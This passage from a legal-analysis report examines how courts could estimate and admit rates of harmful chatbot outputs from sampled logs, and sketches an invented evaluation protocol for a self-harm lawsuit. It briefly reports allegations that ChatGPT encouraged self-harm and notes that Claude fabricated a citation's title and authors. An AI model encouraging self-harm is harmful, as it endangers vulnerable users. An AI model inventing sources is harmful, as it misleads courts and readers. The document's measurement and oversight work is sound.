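The lower-limit rule would cut the penalty by 63% with the smallest sample but only 7% with the largest, which would give the state a reason to request more logs. But a company that had deleted logs could benefit from the resulting small sample, and a judge could reasonably refuse the reduction in that case.

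The rule also doesn't protect a company against mislabelling. In the sample of 20 million, each conversation labelled harmful represents 500, so wrongly labelling one as harmful adds $1.25 million to the best estimate. The company should be able to contest every positive label, as Medicare providers can.

Medicare's rule for missing records would work badly for AI outputs. If a provider doesn't produce the records for a sampled bill, CMS counts the bill as improper. The news organisations say OpenAI replaced 731,402 sampled conversations because of processing errors. If each of those counted as a copy, they would far outnumber the 24 instances that OpenAI's expert found.

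Judges must define a violation before anyone can count violations. In People v. Johnson & Johnson (2022), a California trial judge counted about 275,000 violations in the misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants and imposed $1,250 for each. An appeals court cut about $42 million from the $344 million penalty because there was no evidence of what sales staff had said in individual conversations. Chat logs would provide such evidence for the sampled conversations, but a company could cite this ruling against penalties for the rest. In the eight states' suit over OpenAI's safety claims, the court might count misleading statements, or the consumers who saw them, instead of harmful replies.

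In Wakefield v. ViSalus (2022), a jury found more than 1.8 million unlawful automated calls, so damages at the legal minimum of $500 per call came to $925 million. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether the total was so large that it violated due process.

### When damages depend on works

US copyright law usually sets statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A copyright owner gets one award per work from a defendant, so these limits don't depend on how many times Claude reproduced each of the 499 songs in Concord. For all 499 songs, the ordinary range would be $374,250 to about $15 million, and the maximum for wilful infringement about $75 million.

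A jury can consider how widespread the copying was when choosing an amount within the statutory range. The rate of copying matters more if the owners seek their actual losses instead, since each copy might represent a lost sale or licence fee. But if the court finds that Anthropic infringed all 499 songs by training on them, proof that Claude also reproduced them would not add a second set of statutory awards.

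If the plaintiffs rely on outputs alone, they need to know which works the chatbot copied. The 48,000 instances of news copying by ChatGPT estimated earlier could involve 48,000 different articles or repeated copies of 500 popular ones. At the minimum of $750 per work, damages would be $36 million in the first case and $375,000 in the second. An expert should therefore report the number of different works in the sample as well as the number of copies. The parties may also disagree about what counts as a work, because the law treats all parts of a compilation as one work. Counting each newspaper issue instead of each article could change the total far more than a better estimate of the rate would.

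In claims over removed copyright notices, by contrast, statutory damages are $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. If each of the 68 alleged cases of ChatGPT regurgitating news were a violation, damages would be $170,000 to $1.7 million. If only the five cases that OpenAI's expert left open were violations, damages would be $12,500 to $125,000. If the 108 million conversations were a random sample of 40 billion, which is doubtful, extrapolating from the 68 cases would give about 25,000 violations and damages of $63 million to $630 million.

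## How judges decide whether to admit an estimate

A federal judge can exclude an estimate whose method is unreliable, so a jury may never hear OpenAI's figure of 0.00012% or a competing estimate. The party offering an excluded estimate cannot use it at summary judgment or at trial.

The test is in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A qualified witness may give an expert opinion if it (a) will help the judge or jury, (b) rests on sufficient facts or data, (c) comes from reliable principles and methods, and (d) applies those methods reliably to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has explicitly required the party offering the expert to show that each condition is more likely than not met.

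The Supreme Court had already adopted the standard for questions of admissibility in 1987. But according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), many courts and litigants were treating Rule 702's requirements as questions of weight, meaning how much the jury should believe the expert. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the evidence rules.

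The party offering an estimate has to show that the method is reliable, not that the rate is correct. A judge can therefore admit two estimates that contradict each other and leave the jury to choose between them.

The large group of suits over suicide and self-harm is in a California state court, where Rule 702 doesn't apply. The state's leading case is Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California (2012), in which an expert estimated a small dental implant company's lost profits at between about $200 million and over $1 billion. The California Supreme Court ruled that the trial judge could exclude the estimate as speculation. California also requires a new scientific technique to be generally accepted among scientists before a party can use it, and a defendant could argue that this rule covers labelling by a language model.

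### What the Daubert factors mean for a rate

In Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions that help a federal judge assess whether expert testimony is reliable. They include whether the method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it in print, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. The Court later stressed that the list is flexible, so a judge can admit an estimate without a good answer to every question.

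An estimate is fairly easy to test when both sides hold the same logs. The expert for the Times and Daily News group reportedly found a rate of 0.00011%. If that expert also divided by 20 million conversations, the rate implies about 22 instances, close to the 24 that OpenAI's expert found. That agreement would support both methods if the two experts were counting the same thing.

The error rate is harder to establish, because a margin of error covers only chance in the sampling, and the judge will also want to know how often the search or the reviewers make mistakes. Suppose an expert plants 500 copied passages in test conversations and the software finds 460 of them. The expert can then report that the search misses about 8% of copies of that kind, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 11%.

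An expert can cite textbooks and decades of use to support random sampling and exact intervals. But no published standard defines how many matching words make a copy, or when sympathy for a suicidal user becomes encouragement, so the expert has to justify those choices based on the legal claim.

Daubert also requires that testimony "fit" the question in dispute. Judge Stephanos Bibas applied that requirement, along with qualification and a reliable method, in the AI copyright case Thomson Reuters v. Ross (*Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas, 2023). A rate across all ChatGPT conversations fits an argument about what most people use ChatGPT for, but it fits poorly with a claim that the safeguards fail suicidal teenagers. Law360 reported a similar difficulty in Concord, where Judge Lee complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output. Nobody can say whether a rate fits a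 category that the parties haven't defined.

### Exclusion or reduced weight

Lawyers defending an imperfect estimate often cite Bazemore v. Friday, a 1986 case about racial differences in pay. Secretariat's *Statistics Tools Chart A Path For AI Use In Expert Testimony* (2025) summarises the lesson of the case: imperfections affect weight, not admissibility, so long as the analysis is valid and addresses the key variables. That condition has mattered more since the 2023 amendment. In its note on the amendment, the committee says courts were wrong to hold that the sufficiency of an expert's data and the application of the method are generally questions of weight.

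In EcoFactor v. Google (2025), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ordered a new trial on damages after a $20 million verdict because the damages expert had testified that other companies agreed to a particular royalty rate, and their licences did not support this. In Engilis v. Monsanto (2025), which binds Judge Lee, the Ninth Circuit said that Rule 702 contains no presumption in favour of admitting expert testimony.

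No judge appears to have ruled on the admissibility of a harmful-output rate estimated from chat logs. From the wording of the rule, these outcomes seem likely:

| Objection | Part of Rule 702 | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The rate covers all users, but the claim is about suicidal teenagers | (a) | Exclusion on that claim |
| The expert gives a success rate but saw only successful prompts | (b) | Exclusion |
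| Nobody compared the AI model's labels with human ones | (c) | Exclusion |
| The expert pooled periods sampled at different rates without weights | (d) | Exclusion unless corrected |
| Reviewers disagreed about a few replies | None | Reduced weight |
| The margin of error is 40% | Usually none | Reduced weight |

The second objection could arise in Concord. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Should Anthropic get discovery of Concord Music's investigatory prompts and outputs* (2025) points out that expert testimony about the publishers' investigation would need to be based on sufficient facts. An expert could still use the successful prompts alone to show that Claude can output lyrics.

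The last row depends on the purpose of the estimate. A 40% margin of error does little to weaken a claim that copying is extremely rare, but the California Supreme Court rejected a 43% margin in Duran, where the estimate determined what the bank owed.

### How courts judge surveys

Judges have much more experience with surveys than with chat logs, but a sample of conversations is a survey in the sense used in the American Bar Foundation's *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (2011). Its abstract explains that surveys can count objects, such as the trees in a forest, as well as measure people's opinions.

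When assessing a survey, courts ask whether the expert chose the right population, drew a representative sample, asked clear, non-leading questions, and recorded and analysed the replies properly. They also prefer interviewers who don't know which answer would help the client. Most of these criteria also apply to AI logs, with the sampling frame in place of the population and reviewers who don't know which side is paying in place of the interviewers. An adversarial prompt in a test of the model resembles a leading question, because either may have induced the answer.

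Courts have usually admitted surveys despite challenges. In Fortune Dynamic v. Victoria's Secret (2010), a trademark case, an expert had shown people two products side by side online, though shoppers wouldn't see them that way. The trial judge excluded the survey, but the Ninth Circuit held that faults in its format and conduct affected its weight, not its admissibility. In Schering v. Pfizer (1999), the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Stein, took a similar view of errors in survey methods. Both decisions predate the 2023 amendment, so an expert would be unwise to count on the same leniency for a sample drawn from the wrong conversations.

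### What the Reference Manual adds

Federal judges often consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, published by the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies, though it isn't binding. The fourth edition includes the *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025) and the *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025). It also has new chapters on computer science and artificial intelligence, according to Mondaq's *New Manual on Scientific Evidence Offers Updated Rule 702 Roadmap for Courts*. According to Dellefave's *What the New Reference Manual for Scientific Evidence Teaches Us About AI* (2026), the manual describes judges as "AI gatekeepers" who are likely to apply Rule 702 and Daubert to AI-generated evidence much as they do to other evidence. Dellefave expects disputes over admissibility to depend partly on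 what each side can learn about the algorithms and their training data.

The statistics chapter of the 2011 edition gave a warning about sampling that applies to the 20 million ChatGPT conversations. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* used 2.4 million replies to predict that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt by 57% to 43%, but Roosevelt won by 62% to 38%. The people who replied weren't representative of voters, and the chapter explained that a confidence interval doesn't account for this kind of error.

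A deleted conversation is like a person who doesn't answer a survey. The manual's 2000 edition repeated a rule of thumb from older federal guidelines that researchers could generally treat a survey with a response rate of at least 90% as a random sample. A rate below 75% called for greater scrutiny, and one below 50% for significant caution. OpenAI's sample would meet the 90% threshold, since even the plaintiffs' numbers imply that about 91% of the originally selected conversations remained in it.

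The rule of thumb that a high response rate is reassuring works badly for rare events. Suppose 91% of people answer a survey and half of them say yes. Whatever the other 9% think, the true share must lie between 45.5% and 54.5%. But if only one conversation in a million contains a copy, a missing 9% of conversations could hold most of the copies. So even when the response rate is high, a judge should ask why the other conversations are missing.

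### When an AI model assigns the labels

Lawyers already expect experts to use AI for this kind of counting. *AI Use In Class Actions Comes With Risks And Rewards*, by Jones, Mattson and Shakotko, describes its use in false advertising cases to measure how often a company's marketing contains an alleged misrepresentation. An expert in the eight states' suit against OpenAI could use AI to count the company's safety claims in the same way.

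Courts are more tolerant of an AI tool when less of the expert's opinion comes from it. In a New York case over an axe whose head came loose, an expert finished a report on safer designs and then asked ChatGPT the best way to attach the head, and its answer agreed with the report. The judge saw "little risk" that this had impaired the expert's judgement and admitted the testimony, according to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*. That expert would have had the same opinion without ChatGPT, whereas an expert whose count of harmful outputs consists of a model's labels would have no estimate without the model. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) warns that judges may exclude analysis that an expert has left to an AI tool and can't explain.

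The closest ruling on large-scale labeling concerns document review. On 30 June 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who sits in the same federal district as Judge Lee, rejected objections to LinkedIn's plan to use a generative AI product to help identify relevant documents, as Davies, Wenzel and Guruli report in *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools* (2026). The ruling helps show that AI review is a normal litigation tool, but a document search only has to be reasonable, while an expert's count has to satisfy Rule 702.

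A proposed Rule 707 would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert. Suppose an employee of a chatbot company, who knows nothing about how its monitoring software works, prints a chart from that software showing that 0.01% of replies are harmful. Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on the software, but less clearly covers the employee. Under Rule 707, the company would have to meet essentially the same reliability requirements with either witness.

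The rule is not in force. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public could comment until February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admitted without an expert. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft but did not advance it, and planned to have technical experts examine it in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

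The draft's explanatory note is still useful to a lawyer questioning an expert about AI labels. Furman sets out what a judge would usually consider, including whether:

- someone has validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case
- its training data represent the population in question
- others can reproduce or audit its output
- people independent of the developer have evaluated it
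- the opponent has received enough information about how and why it works

The note also covers systems that nobody can explain, and large language models can fairly be described that way. Under the note, a judge should usually find such a system's methods unreliable, but a party can overcome this by explaining how the system was trained and showing through validation studies that its error rate is low.

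When a harm is rare, the model's false alarm rate has to be extremely low. If people read 1,000 ordinary replies and agree with the model that every one is harmless, the model could still, by the rule of three, be wrongly flagging up to 0.3% of harmless replies. If the true rate of harm is 0.001%, false alarms at that limit would outnumber real cases by about 300 to one.

### Handing over the prompts

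Small changes to prompts, the written instructions an expert gives a language model, can change the labels the model assigns. On 18 May 2026, in Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell, a federal court in Connecticut ordered an environmental group to hand over the prompts its expert had used to analyse documents. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) reports that the court considered the prompts part of the expert's method. Rule 26 governs what experts must disclose before trial.

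The group said that it had used the prompts only to narrow down a large set of documents. The court replied, in effect, that the narrowing determined what evidence the expert saw. Spencer Fane connects this to Rule 702, because the same prompt can give different outputs and developers update and retire their models. The reasoning applies even more strongly to a rate, since a prompt that narrows 20 million conversations to 10,000 candidates also limits how many harmful outputs can be counted.

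The order may be overturned. Mayer Brown (2026) reported in June that the district judge had paused it while considering the group's objections. The group says, among other things, that an agreement between the parties protects such research materials and that the request came too late.

### The citation that Claude invented

The best-known dispute over an expert in Concord v. Anthropic concerned a citation, not statistics. At the hearing on 13 May 2025, the publishers' lawyers told Magistrate Judge van Keulen that an article cited by Anthropic's expert, Olivia Chen, did not exist and that its supposed authors had never worked together. They asked to question Chen and to have her whole declaration struck. Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?* notes that Anthropic had submitted the declaration to support a sample of 1 million records.

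Anthropic investigated and called the citation error an honest mistake. Someone had found a real article through Google, then asked Claude to format the citation. Claude kept the correct link but made up a title and authors. Anthropic said a person had checked the citations by hand and missed the error. Van Keulen, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, found it hard to see how a human check could miss a completely different title. She also noted that Judge Lee requires lead trial counsel to certify that they have personally verified the accuracy of any filing prepared with AI, and that nobody had provided this certification.

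She called it "a plain and simple AI hallucination" but thought it less serious than it first appeared, because the underlying article was real. She struck only paragraph 9, where Chen defended a 25% margin of error. She also wrote that the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration and that this was a factor in her conclusion.

The judge might have ordered a smaller sample without the false citation, but the figures don't show that she would have. She ordered 5 million pairs, which was five times what Anthropic offered, and the publishers had asked for about 4.9 times what she ordered. Her figure was therefore almost exactly halfway between the two proposals in proportional terms. She also adopted the prevalence that Chen had used and relied on Chen's hearing testimony about acceptable margins.

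Other judges have been harsher. In Kohls v. Ellison, a Minnesota case over a law against political deepfakes, a federal judge excluded an expert's entire declaration in January 2025 because it cited articles that did not exist. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* (2026) reports that a federal court in Tacoma excluded an expert in LeDouxx v. Outliers in August 2026 because the expert's report had AI-invented citations. The court had sanctioned the plaintiff's lawyer a month earlier over dozens of inaccurate citations. Van Keulen was deciding how much evidence Anthropic had to produce, not whether a jury could hear Chen, so her leniency is only limited reassurance for an expert whose trial report contains a similar error.

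### Challenges in the AI copyright cases

The main challenge to the ChatGPT log estimates so far is about how OpenAI handled the data. The New York Times and the other news organisations want the court to sanction OpenAI by barring it from relying on the 20 million conversations. A judge could do this even if OpenAI's expert had analysed the conversations perfectly.

Stein has struck one expert's report in the OpenAI litigation, but that ruling has no bearing on the logs. PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026) reports that on 6 October he struck a supplemental report by the authors' expert Michael Lasinski and barred the authors from relying on a paper about AI-generated books flooding the market. OpenAI and Microsoft had alleged that the authors' lawyers funded the paper, which the authors and the researchers denied under oath. Stein did not decide whether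 the lawyers had funded it, because the authors had already agreed not to use the paper.

The judge may not need to rule on the experts on the logs for some time. In Thomson Reuters v. Ross, Judge Bibas decided summary judgment without considering the expert testimony on damages and substantial similarity, then postponed the challenges to that testimony until trial.

A ruling on AI labelling could come sooner from a different case. Authors are suing Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML, which admits downloading Books3, a collection of pirated books, for use in AI training. According to Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026), the defendants want to exclude a witness who they say asked ChatGPT whether a model had memorised books and then parroted its answers. Mealey's *Authors* (2026) describes what is probably the reply, in which authors argue that their expert's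 use of a language model as a judge easily meets the standard for admission.

The two descriptions could fit the same work, but the difference matters because it affects whether the method can be tested. Asking ChatGPT whether another model memorised a book yields little more than an unsupported answer. If ChatGPT is instead given the model's output, the original text and written criteria for comparing them, its results can be tested against human labels. On 18 December, Judge Charles Breyer will hear motions to exclude two witnesses, Shawn Shan and Mark Seeley, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). The case concerns tests of a model, so even a ruling in the authors' favour would not settle how to sample users' conversations.

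### England and the European Union

Judges decide nearly all English civil cases without a jury, so there is no equivalent of a Daubert hearing. Instead, the courts control expert evidence at an earlier stage. A party needs the court's permission to use an expert, the evidence must be reasonably required, and the expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client. The court can also order both sides to share one expert, which would avoid two definitions of a harmful output.

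English judges are stricter than American ones about surveys. Guidelines from Imperial Group v. Philip Morris (1984) require a party to disclose every survey it carried out, all the answers, and the instructions given to interviewers and coders. For chatbots, the same rules would cover failed prompts and the instructions given to an AI labeller, both of which American parties have fought over. In Interflora v. Marks & Spencer (2012), the Court of Appeal said that a judge should admit a survey only if it is likely to have real value that justifies the cost.

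An English court has also had to decide a case without a reliable rate. Getty Images complained that Stability AI's image generator produced pictures with Getty's watermarks. In November 2025 Justice Joanna Smith found trademark infringement by some early versions of the model but called her findings "extremely limited in scope". The claim over later versions failed for lack of evidence that real users in the UK had generated such watermarks, since Getty's own prompting could show only what the model was able to produce.

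In the European Union, national rules govern most questions of evidence, and judges in countries such as Germany and France commonly appoint the expert. A new EU directive on defective products covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, if a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A court could therefore find a product defective without an estimate of how often it produces harmful outputs, if the company withheld its logs.

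A regulator may also produce the estimate. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. Such a test would have the same problem as any other prompting study unless the evaluators also knew what users ask. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a way to get data from the largest online platforms, and the Act covers Grok's public replies on X. It also forbids national courts from contradicting a Commission decision on the same matter. If the Commission based a finding against X on an estimated rate of harmful images, X's best chance to dispute the sampling would therefore be before the Commission or in a challenge to its decision in the EU's courts.

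## An evaluation design that could withstand challenge

Suppose a state sues the maker of a chatbot, alleging that it too often encourages self-harm when users disclose suicidal thoughts. This case and its numbers are invented, but real lawsuits make similar allegations. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia allege that ChatGPT coaches users to harm themselves. OpenAI responds that no system can be perfect and that it has built protections for younger users. The states sued in eight separate state courts, so without a shared protocol the cases could produce eight rates that can't be compared.

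### The question, the denominator and the threshold

In this example, the company set the threshold itself when it told parents that its chatbot encourages self-harm in fewer than one in 100 conversations where a user discloses suicidal thoughts. The state says that claim is false. Arizona's real suit also alleges deception about safety (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*).

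The legal question is therefore whether the rate among the state's users was above 1% in the year the advertisements ran. This question concerns all such conversations together, and courts have let plaintiffs answer questions of this kind with a sample. If the company had said only "rarely", the judge would ideally decide what that meant before anyone saw a result.

The denominator is the number of conversations that year in which a user in the state disclosed suicidal thoughts, and the numerator is the number of those in which at least one later reply encouraged self-harm. Both parties write criteria with examples and agree that praising a plan, supplying a method or talking the user out of seeking help counts as encouragement, and that a scene in an obvious work of fiction doesn't.

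### Preserving the logs and checking for deletion bias

The state asks for a preservation order on the day it sues. The order covers conversations, every model version used that year, and the hidden instructions and filters that went with each version.

The company's usage records show 30 million conversations in the state that year, of which users have deleted three million. The company lists the remaining 27 million and gives the court a digital fingerprint of each, a short code computed from the text. If anyone later altered a conversation or swapped it for another, the fingerprint would no longer match.

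Nobody can read the three million deleted conversations, but the parties can study newer deleted ones. For one month after the order, the company keeps deleted conversations in a separate store that the experts may use only for this check. A classifier that flags conversations that might contain a disclosure flags deleted ones three times as often as kept ones, so users delete about 25% of conversations with disclosures, compared with 10% of all conversations.

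Reviewers then read 1,500 flagged conversations from each group. They find 1,000 disclosures in each group, with encouragement of self-harm in 18 of the deleted conversations and 15 of the kept ones. The rate is 1.2 times as high among deleted conversations as among kept ones, but with so few cases the true ratio could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 2.5.

### The pilot and the main sample

In the year at issue, the classifier flags 60,000 of the 27 million kept conversations. A neutral expert draws 400 of the flagged conversations at random for a pilot, and two clinicians read each one. About two-thirds contain a real disclosure, and four contain encouragement of self-harm. The clinicians often disagree about replies that sympathise with a wish to die without endorsing it, so the parties add examples of such replies to the criteria.

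Only the neutral expert sees the count of four. The parties learn how often the clinicians disagreed and how big the main sample needs to be, but not which side the pilot results help, because a party that knew might try to renegotiate the definition of harm. The criteria have changed, so the expert discards the pilot's labels.

A language model then scores the 60,000 flagged conversations for possible encouragement. Clinicians read the 2,000 highest-scoring conversations and a random 10% of the rest. Inaccurate scores would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it.

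| Group | Conversations | Read | Weight | Disclosures found | Harmful found | Estimated disclosures | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 1,500 | 420 | 1,500 | 420 |
| Other flagged | 58,000 | 5,800 | 10 | 3,850 | 18 | 38,500 | 180 |
| Total | 60,000 | 7,800 | | 5,350 | 438 | 40,000 | 600 |

The weighted rate is 600 out of 40,000, or 1.5%. Without the weights it would be 438 out of 5,350, or 8.2%, which the state's lawyers should not quote. With a plain random sample of the flagged conversations, each clinician would have needed to do about 16,000 readings, instead of 7,800, for the same precision.

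The classifier may also have missed disclosures among the other 26.94 million conversations. Reviewers read a random sample of 20,000 of them and find two disclosures, neither followed by encouragement. That suggests the classifier missed about 2,700 disclosures in all, and probably no more than 9,700.

### Labelling and correction for error

Two clinicians label each conversation independently and blind. If either labels a conversation harmful, it goes to a panel of three senior clinicians. Each side nominates one member and the neutral expert chooses the third. The panel reads the disputed and agreed cases mixed with harmless ones, and decides each by majority. In the main sample, 750 conversations reach the panel because at least one clinician labeled them harmful. The panel confirms 438 as harmful, but only 321 of them unanimously.

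Because the panel rereads every conversation that a clinician labelled harmful, it should catch most false alarms. Misses are harder to find, so the neutral expert hides 200 test conversations among the real ones, all of which both sides agreed beforehand were harmful. The clinicians and panel count 180 of these as harmful, or 90%. Dividing the count of 600 by 0.9 gives about 667 harmful conversations, and a corrected rate of 1.67%.

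This correction may be too small, because reviewers probably miss subtle encouragement more often than the clear cases in the test.

### The interval and how much it depends on assumptions

Clinicians read every conversation in the high-score group, so nearly all the sampling error comes from the 18 harmful ones found in the other group. The exact 95% interval for 18 events is about 10.7 to 28.4. Each of the 18 counts ten times, so the total before correction is between about 527 and 704, and the rate is between 1.3% and 1.8%. Allowing for uncertainty in the 90% catch rate and the number of disclosures, the final interval is about 1.4% to 2.0%.

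The parties agree in advance which assumptions the expert will vary:

| Assumption | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.67% | 1.4% to 2.0% |
| No correction for missed cases | 1.50% | 1.3% to 1.8% |
| Unanimous panel, no correction | 1.05% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| 9,700 missed disclosures, all answered safely | 1.34% | 1.2% to 1.6% |
| No encouragement in deleted conversations | 1.25% | 1.1% to 1.5% |
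| Encouragement 2.5 times as common in deleted conversations | 2.29% | 2.0% to 2.7% |

The definition of encouragement matters most. If an output counts as encouragement only when the panel is unanimous, the interval includes rates below 1%. The state could still meet the civil standard, because if every rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the rate under this stricter definition exceeds 1% would be about 80%.

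The company's best argument combines three assumptions: that the rate needs no correction for missed cases, that 9,700 disclosures were missed, and that no deleted conversation contained encouragement. Together, they lower the rate to about 0.9%. But the third assumption contradicts the deletion check, which found encouragement in 18 deleted conversations.

### What a court could find

At the civil standard, this evidence would support a finding that the chatbot encouraged self-harm in more than 1% of the relevant conversations that year, and therefore that the advertisement was false. It would not support a finding that the rate was above 2%. Nor would it show that users in other states had the same experience, or that the current model is as bad, since the company may have changed it.

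The estimate also says nothing about whether a reply injured anyone.

For penalties, the state could prove 438 harmful conversations directly, because people read them. It would have to extrapolate to count the other 229 or so, which a court might not allow. A cautious state might seek penalties only for the 438 and use the estimated rate to prove that the advertisement was false.

### The cost

| Task | Conversations | Readings |
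|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 400 | 800 |
| Deletion check | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Main sample | 7,800 | 15,600 |
| Hidden test conversations | 200 | 400 |
| Check for missed disclosures | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Panel | 1,300, all from the rows above | 3,900 |
| Total | 31,400 | 46,700 |

If clinicians spend five minutes on each conversation, panel members spend ten, and the quick check for missed disclosures takes half a minute, the reading would take about 2,700 hours. Ten people could finish in seven weeks. At $150 an hour for clinicians and $50 for the quick check, the reading would cost roughly $390,000. Engineers, lawyers and the neutral expert would probably add more than that to the total.

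The amount of review is manageable because the rate is measured only over conversations with a disclosure. The 667 harmful conversations are 1.67% of those, but only 0.0025% of the 27 million. If the company had promised a rate below one in 10,000 disclosures, a rate right at that limit would produce only about four harmful replies in the 40,000 disclosures, and reviewers would have to read nearly all 40,000 to learn anything useful.

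### Fixing the rules before anyone sees a result

The judge should turn the protocol into an order before the expert draws the main sample. In Concord, Magistrate Judge van Keulen barred Anthropic from later disputing that its sample was representative. An order here could bar both sides from disputing the sample's representativeness, while leaving them free to challenge individual labels. If a party later wants a different definition, the expert can also calculate the rate under that definition but has to report the original rate beside it.

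The expert picks the random numbers for the sample in front of both sides, after the company has filed its fingerprints. Software records every version of the code, every prompt given to a language model and every analysis anyone runs.

The state has to disclose both the failed and successful prompts its investigators used, and give the company the investigators' account names so that the expert can remove their conversations from the sampling frame. The company has to disclose its own internal tests on self-harm, including any that had unfavorable results. It also keeps a working copy of each model version. If it claims that a new filter has solved the problem, the expert can replay the harmful conversations with and without the filter.

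### A neutral expert

Federal judges can appoint an expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and many states have a similar rule. Both sides can suggest names. The expert must share any findings with both sides, and either side can question the expert under oath before trial and again in front of the jury. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert, in proportions the judge sets. Each side can still hire its own experts.

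Judges seldom use their power to appoint experts. In a survey that Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging published in 1993, only about a fifth of federal judges had ever appointed one. The best-known example is the litigation over silicone breast implants, in which Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists in 1996 to assess whether the implants caused disease. They reported two years later that the evidence did not support a link.

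Jurors may defer too readily to an expert the judge has chosen, and if that expert makes a mistake, there may be no rival estimate to reveal it. The protocol reduces this risk by giving each side's expert the same labels and code. Those experts can then recalculate the rate and argue about specific choices, which is more useful to a jury than two unrelated estimates.

### A secure place to read private conversations

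*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how patent lawyers already examine an opponent's secret source code. They read it on secured computers and may not take copies away, and every inspection is logged. Similarly, European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not change them.

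Reviewers could read the conversations in the same way, on computers without internet access and with names masked. Only labels, totals and a few conversations shown to the judge under seal would leave the room. The company would probably supply the computers, so the neutral expert should check the conversations against the fingerprints and make sure company staff can't see the labels during the review.

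The judge also needs to decide what reviewers should do if they find a user who still seems to be in danger. Masking names protects privacy but prevents reviewers from contacting anyone. The company could keep the key that links names to conversations and pass urgent cases to its own crisis staff.

### Who could run the evaluation

Each side's expert will know the legal claim well and expect hostile questions, but the two will probably choose different definitions and cite different rates. Regulators can often demand data before a lawsuit begins. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor harm from companion chatbots. Federal rules also let a civil court admit factual findings from an official investigation unless they seem untrustworthy. In the invented case, though, the state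 is the plaintiff, and a judge may well distrust findings the state prepared for its own suit.

A newer possibility is to give independent evaluators access inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that assesses advanced AI models. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include technical expertise and holding no equity in the company. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes) reports that METR has six people there with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). That is an improvement on the terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which Anthropic could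 have blocked entirely, although it redacted nothing.

Redaction remains a serious problem for evaluations used in court. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this, which helps the public decide how far to trust the report. However, a judge applying Rule 702 and the opposing expert both have to see the facts behind an opinion.

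OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The published terms are mostly narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce accepts no payment, will report which requests OpenAI declined, and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

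Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and can explain the limits of its work publicly, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's staff, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. That restriction would matter in a dispute over logs, because the engineer who knows why some conversations are missing from them may not be on the approved list. NPR also quotes OpenAI as saying that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

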